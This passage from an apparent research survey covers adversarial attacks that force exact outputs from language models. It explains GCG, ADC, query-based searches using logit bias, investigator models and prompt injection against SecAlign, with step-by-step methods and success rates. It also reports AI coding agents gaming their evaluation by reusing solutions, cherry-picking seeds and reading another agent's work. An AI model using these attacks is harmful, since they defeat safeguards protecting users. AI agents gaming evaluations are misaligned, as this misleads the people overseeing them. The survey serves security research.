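To measure how precisely an attack can control a model's output, Zou and colleagues collected 500 harmful strings, including profanity, threats, misinformation and dangerous suggestions. The strings are 3 to 44 tokens long and average 16. An attack succeeds only if the model writes the exact string.

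They ran each method on the first 100 strings. The user's whole message consisted of 20 tokens that the search could choose freely, and each search ran for 500 steps:

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |

AutoPrompt and GCG tested the same number of candidates per step, so nearly all of the gap between their results must come from GCG searching every position at once, which Zou and colleagues call a "seemingly minor change".

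GCG's success on 16-token strings may be a smaller advance over ARCA's three-token comments than it appears, because the tasks were very different. GCG's prompts were longer and could include words from the target. It also attacked chat models, which are trained to follow instructions, and a request to repeat a sentence is easy to follow.

Success rates also depend on the set-up. In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on a 574-string version of the list. Its success rate was 90.6% on a later version of Vicuna, close to the original result, but only 41.3% on Llama-2.

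GCG is better known as a jailbreak method. In that use, the target is only the start of a reply, such as "Sure, here is", and the attack often gets past a model's safety training.

### Blending tokens and then sharpening them

PEZ and GBDA, the two methods that scored zero, use continuous relaxations instead of swapping tokens directly. They drop the rule that every position must hold one real token. In GBDA, each position has a weight for every token in the vocabulary, and the model receives a blend of the tokens' vectors, such as 60% "install" and 40% "reboot". The weights can change in tiny steps, so ordinary gradient descent can optimize them.

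A weighted blend of tokens can't be typed as a prompt, so the search must eventually convert it into real tokens. Taking the token with the largest weight usually makes the loss jump, because no single token is close to the blend. The same problem occurred when He and Glass rounded their vectors.

Hu and colleagues' method, Adaptive Dense-to-Sparse Constrained Optimization (ADC), removes tokens from the blend gradually:

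1. Start with random weights. The full method runs 16 different starts in parallel.
2. Adjust the weights with gradient descent to lower the token-forcing loss.
3. Count how many target tokens the model still gets wrong. If the count is w, keep only the e^w largest weights at each position and set the rest to zero.
4. Round each blend to its top token and check whether that prompt produces the target. If not, return to step 2.

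Step 3 restricts the search more tightly as the model's output gets closer to the target. When the model gets ten target tokens wrong, ADC keeps about 22,000 weights per position, which is hardly a restriction. With three wrong, it keeps about 20. With one wrong, the limit is 2.7, so in a 20-token prompt ADC keeps three weights at 14 randomly chosen positions and two at the other six. When the model gets every target token right, each position keeps a single weight, and the blend has become a real prompt.

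Relaxed searches often use a softmax to keep the token weights positive, but a token whose weight has fallen almost to zero then receives almost no gradient and can hardly return. Hu and colleagues' method, ADC, avoids this by adjusting the weights directly, so a discarded token can come back at the next step.

They also tried a hybrid called ADC+, which runs ADC with eight starts and then gives its best prompt to GCG for up to 100 steps. These are the shares of the 574 harmful strings that each method forced:

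| Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna-7B (v1.5) | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Maximum computing cost, relative to GCG | 100% | 93% | 67% |

(Hu and colleagues give GCG's cost as 2.57 million runs of the model. Their own settings imply about 257,000, and the percentages in the last row only make sense with the lower number.)

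On Llama-2, ADC alone did worse than GCG, but the hybrid did much better than either. Hu and colleagues explain that ADC's large, fixed-size steps slow it down once the loss is low. It seems to work well to use blending to get near a working prompt and then swap tokens to finish.

Restricting the search to real tokens still weakens the attack. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a search for suffixes that recreate a pattern of internal activity linked to answering in German. Twenty input vectors that did not have to match real tokens made one small model answer in German for 97% of prompts and another for 93%, well above what twenty real tokens achieved. The test used only 30 prompts and did not target an exact string, but its results agree with the earlier ones on continuous inputs.

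*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) proposes another relaxation, Soft-GCG, intended to match GCG's performance in less time. It uses the softmax again and, like GBDA, adds random noise to the weights and sharpens each blend towards a single token.

### Choosing better swaps

Other researchers kept GCG's basic steps and improved how it picks candidates. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out a flaw in the shortlist. Suppose token A's vector lies one unit from the current token's vector, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Token B's lies two units in that direction and five units to the side. GCG's formula predicts twice as large a drop for B, although most of the move is sideways and the estimate is less reliable at that distance. TAO-Attack first selects tokens that lie in roughly the right direction, and only then considers their distance.

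*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) changes the gradient with two techniques, LSGM and LILA. Each component of a transformer adds its output to its input, so the gradient flows back partly through the component and partly around it. LSGM shrinks the share that flows through the component. LILA adds a loss on the model's intermediate activity. Each technique beat plain GCG, and the two together did best. *Claudini* calls this family of methods I-GCG, while *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) uses the same name for a different method.

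Among many other variations, MAC averages the gradient over recent steps, Probe Sampling uses a smaller model to screen the candidates, and SlotGCG changes where the tokens go in the prompt. *Breadth Beats Depth* runs many short searches and continues the promising ones.

Developers mostly tested these methods on jailbreaks, which shows little about how well they force exact strings. *Claudini* provides a more useful comparison because it ran 33 published methods on the same task of forcing random tokens. Before any tuning, LSGM had the lowest average loss over five models (3.23), followed by TAO-Attack (3.26), while GCG came eighth (4.43). Several methods meant to improve on GCG did much worse than it, including Faster-GCG (10.8). The comparison is a little unfair to some methods, since the researchers removed parts that only make sense for jailbreaks.

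AutoPrompt's loss averaged 9.24 and ARCA's averaged 7.11, although ARCA beat GCG on both models from Google's Gemma family. On Qwen-2.5-7B, PEZ had a loss of 11.98, which is no better than the loss of about 11.9 from spreading the probability evenly over that model's roughly 150,000 tokens.

### Are larger models harder to force?

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that GCG works less well on larger models. They used it to get harmful answers, and GPT-4o judged that it succeeded 62.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B (the numbers before "B" are billions of parameters). Tan and colleagues think the loss of a larger model varies in a more complicated way, so the search gets stuck more easily.

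This is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the models come from three developers who trained them differently, and the largest one reasons before it answers. Tan and colleagues also tested only 20,000 candidates per search, about 8% of the original number. They were looking for any harmful answer, so their results may not apply to exact strings.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, made a fairer comparison by testing models of different sizes from the same family, mainly on classification. Larger models were harder to fool in some tests but not in others. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, it worked better on one Pythia model than on another about a fiftieth of its size. Larger models were consistently harder to attack on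 the only task that required a written answer, but Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. At every size, the success rate rose smoothly with the computing power used for the attack.

*Claudini*'s results on random strings also suggest that a model's size only partly determines how hard it is to attack. Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B are about the same size, but GCG's loss was 4.15 on the first and 7.62 on the second. Larger models do take more computation to attack, because each run of a model with ten times as many parameters takes about ten times as much computation.

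### AI agents that write the search

*Claudini* used AI coding agents to look for a better method, starting from the code and results of the 33 published ones. The agents wrote search algorithms, which then found the attack prompts. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, programmed a new method, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next one. Apart from a few interventions, the agents worked without human guidance. The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a $200 subscription and five graphics processors.

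Each method could choose 15 input tokens to make the model output 10 randomly chosen tokens, and could use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per target. That is enough to run a 7-billion-parameter model on those 25 tokens about 290,000 times, slightly more than in a standard GCG attack.

The targets were random so that the test would measure little besides the quality of the search. Some sentences are easy to force because the model already gives them a fairly high probability, and a method might look good only because its targets were easy. Jailbreak methods often concentrate on the first word of the reply, which helps if the rest follows naturally. Random tokens don't follow naturally from one another, so the search has to force each one.

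Claude ran 100 experiments with five training targets, first on Qwen-2.5-7B, then on Llama-2-7B and finally on Gemma-7B. For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a conventional program for tuning settings, to run 100 trials of each of the 25 best published methods on Qwen. By its sixth experiment, Claude had reached a lower training loss than Optuna did in any of its 2,500 trials.

On new targets for Qwen, Claude's best method had a loss of 0.26, compared with 2.45 for a tuned version of LSGM. If these are averages per token, as in the printed algorithms, a typical target token had a probability of about 0.77 with Claude's method and 0.09 with tuned LSGM. *Claudini* reports only the loss for this task, so it is unclear how many of the random strings the models would have produced.

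The tenfold improvement is specific to Qwen. These are the average losses on new targets for all five models, where the agents never worked on Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3-8B:

| Model | GCG | GCG, tuned | I-GCG, tuned | ADC | Claude's best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 8.62 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 6.63 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 4.25 | 2.33 |
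| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 2.57 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 2.51 | 4.47 | 1.85 |

Claude's method has the best average, but it is only about a quarter lower than tuned I-GCG's. On Gemma-2-2B, plain ADC beat every method Claude wrote. On Llama-2, even untuned GCG beat Claude's best method, although Claude ran 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. Hu and colleagues had also found that ADC, which Claude's method builds on, did worse than GCG on Llama-2.

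### What the agents changed

Claude made most of its progress by combining published ideas. Its first attempt added several known improvements to GCG and reached a training loss of 5.24 on Qwen. It then applied LSGM to ADC, which brought the loss down to 0.54 after some tuning. ADC averages the losses of its parallel starts, so adding more starts makes each one learn more slowly. Claude next summed the losses instead, which removed this side effect. After another 46 variants with different settings, the loss was 0.12.

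An agent running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, also independently combined ADC with LSGM, and its method had a loss of 0.24 on new targets. Kimi and Claude both used fewer parallel starts than the original ADC, which leaves more steps for each start under a fixed budget.

The other agents did less well. GPT-5.5's best method, excluding its copying shortcut, had a loss of 2.10 on new targets, a little better than the tuned baseline's 2.45. GLM-5.1's method did worse than the baseline, with a loss of 3.64. Each agent had only one main run, so these differences may partly be luck.

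Truly new ideas were rare, and most were ways to escape dead ends. For example, Claude wrote a rule that randomly replaces tokens when one of the starts stops improving. The best method with this rule reached a loss of 0.37, which didn't beat the simpler combination. Many other ideas failed, with losses above 10.

The agents did much worse without the library of published methods. When the researchers gave Claude only GCG and internet access, its best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm, but suggests that the set-up may be the reason. The agents had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a human researcher can try out small parts of one.

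### Shortcuts and cheating

GPT-5.5's method of starting from the target worked because a language model can copy even meaningless tokens. Random targets were meant to rule out such shortcuts but did not prevent this one. Leaving the method out of the main comparison seems reasonable because it later did worse than the tuned baselines on a more realistic task.

In a separate run, after about 95 versions, Claude lengthened its input and reused earlier solutions. It also tried many random seeds and kept those that happened to work well on the training target. Together these tricks cut the training loss from about 1.2 to 0.03.

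In another case, GPT-5.5 detected that a Claude agent was using the same GPUs, looked at Claude's solutions, and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Without new targets and someone checking the runs, the agents' progress would have looked much better than it was.

### From random tokens to prompt injection

The researchers then tested the new methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. It receives untrusted text separately from the user's instruction and has learned not to obey instructions in that text. They tried to make the model answer "Hacked" instead of doing what the user asked. In each of 50 tests, the untrusted text contained a plain request to write that word, followed by 20 tokens chosen by the search.

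The best methods from Claude and Kimi succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best tuned baseline succeeded in 82%. On a smaller version of the model with 8 billion parameters, Kimi's method reached 92% and Claude's 84%. The attacks on the larger model had ten times the computing budget, so the lower rates on the smaller one don't mean that it is more robust.

Neither agent had developed its methods on this model or on prompt injection, so the improvement extended beyond random strings. But the target was a single harmless word, and the injected text already included a request for it. Many of the 20-token suffixes contained readable fragments that repeated the request. The search mainly had to overcome the model's training to ignore such requests, which is a different problem from making a model produce an unlikely sentence.

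In a further experiment, agent-written methods also got past a safeguard model more often than the published ones did.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *Heads of Security* to test their own defence, which adjusts how much attention each part of a model gives to untrusted text. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had 50 attempts to write an attack against it, starting from *Claudini*'s best methods. The target output was a complete command to an outside tool, including the function's name and all its arguments.

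The selected attack combines ADC and LSGM with a stage that swaps real tokens, much like Hu and colleagues' hybrid. It also discards any suffix whose tokens change when converted to text and back. The attacks in *Claudini* skipped this check, so some might have failed when entered as ordinary text.

Shilov and colleagues tried the attack with 120-token suffixes on 200 new tasks from the AgentDojo and InjecAgent collections. They counted an attack as successful if the model carried out the attacker's action, even if the command differed slightly from the target. The attack needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against the new defence as against the undefended model. The SecAlign-trained version of the model was no harder to attack than the original. With the full budget, the attack succeeded on 90% of the InjecAgent tasks against the new defence, compared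 with 95% against the undefended model.

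## Can it be done without access to the model's weights?

GCG and its successors need the model's weights to compute gradients. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, so an attacker has two options. A transfer attack builds the prompt on an open model and sends it unchanged to the private one. A query-based attack sends many prompts to the private model and uses its responses to guide the search.

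Gibberish prompts that GCG finds using one model's weights have not produced exact strings when reused on other models. In 2024, researchers got an OpenAI model to output most of a list of harmful strings by querying it, at about 14 cents per string. However, their search relied on token probabilities, which providers mostly withhold for the newest private models.

### Why exact strings do not transfer

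Zou and colleagues tested prompts built using Vicuna on chatbots whose weights are private. The prompts often got GPT-4 to comply with harmful requests, but hardly ever Claude. Compliance only requires the prompt to tip the model from refusing to answering, while an exact string requires every target token to be the second model's top choice too. If each of 16 tokens independently has an 80% chance of remaining the top choice on another model, the prompt will produce the whole string there about 3% of the time.

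Hayase and colleagues measured this with the 574 harmful strings:

| Method | Local model | Target model | Strings forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, transfer only | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | 0% |
| GCG, transfer only | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | 0% |
| GCG, transfer only | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | 0% |
| GCG, transfer only | Vicuna-7B | Gemma-2-2B | 0% |
| Query-based search | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | 38.8% |
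| Query-based search | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | 79.1% |
| AutoDAN | none | Vicuna-7B | 0.2% |

With Vicuna-13B as the local model and Vicuna-7B as the target, the transfer attack never forced the exact output, while the query-based search succeeded in 38.8% of cases. Both attacks used the same two models, so most of the difference must come from the target's feedback. The 79.1% figure is a best case because the local model in that test was also the target.

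Hayase and colleagues ran AutoDAN, a strong jailbreak method that evolves readable prompts, directly on Vicuna-7B, so its prompts didn't have to transfer from another model. They used the probability of the target string as its score. It forced only one of the 574 strings, and a second version forced none, although its suffixes were more than three times as long as those of the query-based search. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) attributes most of AutoDAN's usual success at jailbreaking to its handwritten starting prompts. Those were written to get models to comply and probably help little in producing one particular sentence. AutoDAN also ran with its default settings, which allowed about as many queries as 128 rounds of the query-based search, so a longer run might have done better.

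Exact outputs can transfer to another model when the input keeps an ordinary meaning. Some of Wallace and colleagues' garbled sentences kept their exact translation on commercial services, but most of each sentence was still intact. GCG's prompts depend much more on how one particular model reacts to a string of odd tokens.

### Letting the remote model rank the candidates

GCG needs the weights only to shortlist token swaps, because testing the shortlist just means running the model. Hayase and colleagues therefore gave the shortlisting to a local model and the testing to the remote one, in a search called Greedy Coordinate Query. With their settings for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, it works like this:

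1. Keep a buffer of the 128 best prompts found so far, each 20 tokens long.
2. Take the best one and make 8,192 copies, each with one randomly chosen token replaced at random.
3. Compute the token-forcing loss of every copy on the local model, Mistral 7B, and keep the 32 lowest.
4. Send those 32 to the remote model and compute their true loss from its token probabilities.
5. If a copy beats the worst prompt in the buffer, it takes that prompt's place. Then return to step 2.

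The buffer also saves money. The attacker computes a candidate prompt's loss one target token at a time and can stop once the running total exceeds the loss of the worst prompt in the buffer, because the search would discard the candidate anyway. Stopping early cut the cost by about 30%.

Hayase and colleagues considered Mistral 7B unsuitable for a pure transfer attack because it had no safety training. It was still good enough for screening, which only requires finding some swaps worth testing.

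The search can even work without a local model. It then tries one random token swap at every position, picks the position where the loss fell most, and tests more random tokens there. On Vicuna-7B, this beat the original GCG by about 30% for the same number of loss evaluations, even though GCG used gradients. *PAL* proposed a similar query-based attack at about the same time, but did not test it on exact harmful strings.

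### The results on GPT-3.5

Hayase and colleagues forced the model to output 79.6% of the 574 strings for at most 10 cents each, and 86.0% for at most 20 cents each. The whole experiment cost $80. The 39 long strings that needed a 40-token prompt cost an average of 41 cents each.

These rates include the 161 targets that the model produced from the starting prompt, before any search. That prompt was repeated copies of the target, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which continues a text instead of answering in a chat, often continued the repetition. Among the other 413 targets, the success rate at 20 cents is about 81%. Those searches also started from copies of the target, and random starting prompts rarely worked. The results are therefore good evidence that an attacker could make this model repeat a string, but weaker evidence that the search could find a trigger input from scratch.

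The successes were not fully repeatable. The API returned slightly different probabilities when given the same prompt again, even with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. When Hayase and colleagues tried each successful prompt once more, 519 of them, or about 90%, produced the target again.

This noise hardly affected the search. The loss for one prompt had a standard deviation of 0.068 across 1,000 measurements, while the best and worst prompts in the buffer usually differed by at least 3. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift in their probabilities can change which one the model picks and prevent an exact match.

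### Reading a probability the API does not show

To rank a prompt, the attacker needs the probability of the target's tokens, including those the model would not have chosen. OpenAI's API once returned this directly for any text in the prompt, but OpenAI removed the feature around September 2023. The API still showed the five most probable tokens at each step, and let users add a bias to any token's logit. Hayase and colleagues used the bias to push the target token into the top five, read its inflated probability q, and corrected for the bias b:

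p = q / (eᵇ(1 − q) + q)

For example, a bias of 6.9 raises a token's true probability of 0.001 to about 0.5. Putting 0.5 and 6.9 into the formula gives back 0.001.

The API accepted only one set of biases per request, so the attacker had to score each target token separately, with the earlier target tokens added to the prompt. For a 20-token prompt and a 16-token target, the attacker pays for 456 tokens per candidate, even though the prompt and target total only 36.

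In March 2024, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the displayed probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a slower method that still worked. The attacker searches for the smallest bias that makes the model choose the target token under greedy decoding, halving the range with each query. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 and the target needs a bias of 5 to overtake it, the target's probability is 0.5 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.003. (The paper's formula adds the bias to the top token's log-probability, but it should subtract it.) Finding a bias between 0 and 20 to within 0.01 takes about 11 queries per target token.

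### What current APIs return

The search from 2024 would not run unchanged on most of the leading private models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the probabilities available from successive models, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the rules for its newer ones:

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 20 most probable tokens |
| GPT-5 | none |
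| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 5 most probable, in some configurations |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | only with reasoning turned off |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 most probable tokens |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | none |
| Claude, all versions | none |

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, write that most commercial providers no longer let users bias the logits or see the probability of any token except the one the model generated. They suggest this may be a response to model-extraction research, which had used both features to work out details of private models, such as the size of their internal vectors. The restrictions also make exact-output attacks harder, which may therefore be a side effect.

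Some interfaces still return token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenAI's and Google's interfaces among those documented as returning up to 20 probabilities per step, but does not claim that every model behind them supports this.

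An API that returns probabilities may not return the ones an attacker needs. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some private APIs return probabilities for the text a model generates but not for a target chosen by the user. If the API shows only the probability of the token the model wrote, an attacker learns a target token's probability only when the model writes that token. For a token with a probability of 0.001, that takes 1,000 samples on average. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is more helpful, especially if the search starts from copies of the target, because many of the target's tokens may already be on the list.

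Testers can also no longer request greedy decoding from some models, which makes an exact match harder to find and repeat. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, and GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature setting. A target may therefore appear only rarely even if each of its tokens is the most probable one.

Many current models also reason before they answer, so the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning, which can differ between runs and which the API may not show. Even if the API returned the probability of every answer token, the attacker would learn only the answer's probability given one particular chain of reasoning.

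### Models that write a prompt for a given answer

An attacker can also train a model to guess which prompt would lead to a chosen output. Most of the work then happens during training, so each new target needs only a few samples instead of a long search.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* describes a way to do this with an existing model and no extra training. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with hidden tokens throughout a text and fills them in over several passes. The attacker fixes the answer and lets the model fill in the prompt before it. If each sampled prompt has a probability α of working, the chance that at least one of N prompts works is:

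1 − (1 − α)ᴺ

With α = 0.001 and the 2,000 samples used for each target in the experiments, this is about 86%. Generating the prompts does not involve the target model, so the same prompts can be tried on any chatbot. These prompts produced harmful answers from open and private models more often than GCG did. However, the experiments did not require an exact match, and another language model rated the answers for harmfulness.

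Exact matches would probably be much rarer. The diffusion model generates prompts that plausibly come before the answer, but many answers are plausible after any prompt. A hundred messages to a support chatbot might lead naturally to "try a clean install", but few would make it the most probable reply.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, ran into this problem and dealt with it by adding feedback from the target model. They trained an "investigator" in two stages:

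1. They collected replies from Llama-3.1-8B to real users' messages, and trained the investigator to predict the message from the reply.
2. They had the investigator propose several prompts for each target string, checked which made the string more probable on Llama, and trained it to prefer those. They repeated this for several rounds.

In a test on ordinary web text, the first stage alone produced prompts that were on topic but did not make the target probable enough. After both stages, the investigator wrote natural-language prompts of at most 128 tokens that made Llama-3.1-8B produce 98.8% of the 574 harmful strings under greedy decoding, taking the best of 25 prompts for each string. The investigator was trained on 5,000 synthetic variations of the same list, so it might do less well on very different strings.

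The investigator often learned to ask the model to repeat the target. Li and colleagues therefore penalised prompts that resembled those from earlier rounds, which led the investigator to other strategies. For example, to get "over the lazy dog", a prompt can ask for those words or supply the beginning of the well-known sentence. On the harmful strings, the investigator still succeeded at least 95% of the time in every round with this penalty.

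Training needs the target model's probabilities, so Li and colleagues could attack private models only by transfer. The prompts built for Llama-3.1-8B forced these shares of the harmful strings on other models:

| Model | Strings forced |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in the system message | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in the user's message | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% |

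These rates are far above the zeros for GCG, probably because a request in plain language means much the same to any model that follows instructions. The private models produced about one target string in ten exactly, and the attack did not need any probabilities from them. The results do not show whether, in the other cases, the models mostly refused or wrote something close to the target.

### Can a filter catch the prompts?

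Most prompts from GCG and from Hayase and colleagues' search look like gibberish, so an operator can try to screen them out. A perplexity filter runs a language model over each incoming message and blocks the message if its tokens are too improbable on average. For a message of n tokens, perplexity is:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Randomly chosen tokens can push it into the thousands or higher. Hayase and colleagues expect a filter that blocks high-perplexity text to detect their attack in its current form, but point out that an attacker could adapt the search to produce more natural text.

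Averaging perplexity over a long message can hide a short attack. If a message has 480 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token attack suffix in which each token has a probability of 1 in 30,000, the perplexity of the whole message is only about 27. Scoring short stretches separately would expose the suffix, but would also flag more harmless text, such as passwords and product codes.

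A perplexity filter may also miss prompts made of repeated copies of the target. A language model can easily predict the copies after the first, so the repetition lowers the prompt's perplexity.

Prompts written by another model are even harder to catch this way. Li and colleagues reward their investigator model for writing fluent prompts as well as successful ones. The prompts in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* had about the same perplexity as ordinary requests, so a threshold strict enough to block them would also block many real users' requests. That paper suggests training chatbots on such prompts instead, and cites later work in which this training made the diffusion attack much less successful.

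## Does every output have an input that produces it?

If prompts have a maximum length, the answer is no, and counting is enough to prove it. A greedy decoder writes one output per prompt, so a model can't have more outputs than prompts. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of prompts of at most L tokens is:

1 + V + V² + … + Vᴸ = (Vᴸ⁺¹ − 1) / (V − 1)

A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vᵀ strings of length T, which outnumber the prompts of up to L tokens whenever T is larger than L. Under deterministic decoding, each prompt produces only one output, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 and prompts of up to 20 tokens, a model can produce at most about one in 50,000 of the 21-token strings. Each additional target token divides that share by another 50,000.

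Sampling changes little. The probabilities of all possible outputs for a given prompt add up to one, so at most 1,000 of them can have a probability of 0.001 or more. Even if all of these count as successes, at least 98% of the 21-token strings remain unreachable.

The counting argument shows that some strings are unreachable, but not which ones. A target can be much longer than its prompt, since a short request to count to a thousand can produce thousands of tokens. Nearly all long strings are gibberish, and so are nearly all the unreachable ones. The number of possible prompts is also only an upper limit on the number of reachable outputs. The actual number is lower because many prompts lead to the same output. The Switchboard chatbot, for example, answered most messages with some form of "i don't know".

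The same argument applies when the attacker chooses a vector instead of tokens, because a computer stores each number with a fixed number of bits. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that vectors of d numbers with b bits each can't produce every string longer than d × b / log₂ V tokens, where V is the vocabulary size. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, the limit is about 1,931 tokens at 16 bits per number. In their experiments, one vector could produce 512 tokens from books but only 316 tokens of random words. For the random words, the vector removed about 2,300 bits of uncertainty, or 7% of the 32,768 bits it could hold in theory.

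### Models that can copy

A model that always obeys "repeat this" can produce any string that fits in its prompt along with the instruction. If the limit is 20 tokens and the instruction takes five, every string of up to 15 tokens has a prompt that produces it. There are fewer possible prompts than strings of 21 tokens, so at that length and above, some strings have no prompt that produces them. It remains open whether every string of 16 to 20 tokens has one.

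A real model asked to copy a text may refuse, add a remark or get an unusual token wrong. Still, a model's ability to copy can make it nearly certain that some input produces the target output, even when a search can't find one.

In *Claudini*, the researchers knew that a solution should exist because the 15 input tokens had room for the ten-token target and a short instruction to repeat it. Yet the strongest published method, with its original settings, ended with an average loss of 4.02 on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B. If that is a per-token average, a typical target token had a probability of about 0.018, and a whole string had a probability of less than one in 10¹⁷. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that random strings were impossible to force.

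Starting the search from a copy of the target cut the loss to 0.04. At that loss, a ten-token string has a probability of about 0.67, which is high enough to guarantee that greedy decoding will produce it.

### What a failed search can prove

A failed search proves that no trigger exists only if it tried every permitted input. He and Glass could try them all for their letter-by-letter models, which had only six input positions. Even when they counted target strings that appeared anywhere inside a longer output, one model produced only 0.36% of the malicious strings and 0.054% of the random ones across all inputs.

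For larger models, testers can only estimate how many triggers a search misses. He and Glass did this by using the Ubuntu chatbot's own replies as targets, so every target had an input that produced it. When they increased the number of starting points and candidate words, the search at first found many more triggers, but its success rate soon levelled off at around 60%. Since the other 40% of targets were also reachable, a plateau in the success rate doesn't show that the remaining targets have no trigger.

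He and Glass were less cautious when one of their continuous searches, which used a strong penalty to push the input towards real words, found no inputs that produced malicious replies. They took this as a hint that such replies might be impossible under greedy decoding. But after rounding to real words, the same kind of search also failed to produce any of the ordinary replies.

Random testing supports a different conclusion. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, worked out how many random prompts a tester has to try before treating an unseen kind of output as rare. If there are N possible kinds, the required number m is:

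m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

Here p is the smallest probability the tester cares about, and δ is the accepted risk of missing something. Suppose the tester sorts replies by whether they contain an insult, so N = 2. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the tester needs 368 prompts. If none of the replies contains an insult, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts from the same source lead to one.

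They go too far in writing that an outcome missing from the sample is unreachable with the stated confidence. The formula ignores every outcome with a probability below p. If a reply has a single trigger among the Ubuntu model's 10⁶⁷ possible inputs, random prompts will almost certainly never find it. The method suits broad properties such as the length or formality of a reply. Even for these, prompts could control the output much better in some models and tasks than in others.

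### Reaching every vector

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) used mathematics instead of search to study which parts of a neural network are surjective when both inputs and outputs are vectors. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it.

Some weight settings make some outputs unreachable. For example, many networks give the same output for every input if all their weights are zero. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call a design "almost always" surjective if the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights, just as a line has zero area on a sheet of paper. For the remaining settings, they also allow a zero-volume set of outputs to be unreachable. They argue that training is random enough to be very unlikely to land on one of the exceptional settings.

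Their main result concerns the residual blocks that make up most modern language models. A block takes a vector x, normalises a copy of it, runs a function f on the copy and adds the result to the original:

g(x) = x + f(N(x))

Normalisation keeps N(x) within a fixed size. If f is continuous, f(N(x)) can therefore never be longer than some number M. To produce a chosen vector y, the attacker needs an x that satisfies:

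x = y − f(N(x))

The right-hand side is always within a distance M of y, so it maps the ball of radius M around y into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point, and that point is the x the attacker needs.

For example, suppose that the input and output are single numbers, the target output y is 5, and the block can change its input by at most 2. An input of 3 gives at most 5, and an input of 7 gives at least 5. The output changes continuously as the input goes from 3 to 7, so some input in that range gives exactly 5.

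The argument extends to sequences of vectors and to any number of stacked blocks. It holds for all blocks of this kind, without exception, because it works for every continuous f. Developers use this arrangement because it makes training more stable, but it also makes the blocks surjective, even when their parts are not. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that ordinary attention by itself is not almost always surjective, and neither are two common kinds of small feed-forward network. In one of these, the internal values can't be negative, so if all the weights leading to one output number are positive, that number can never fall below a fixed minimum.

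### The GPT-2 demonstration

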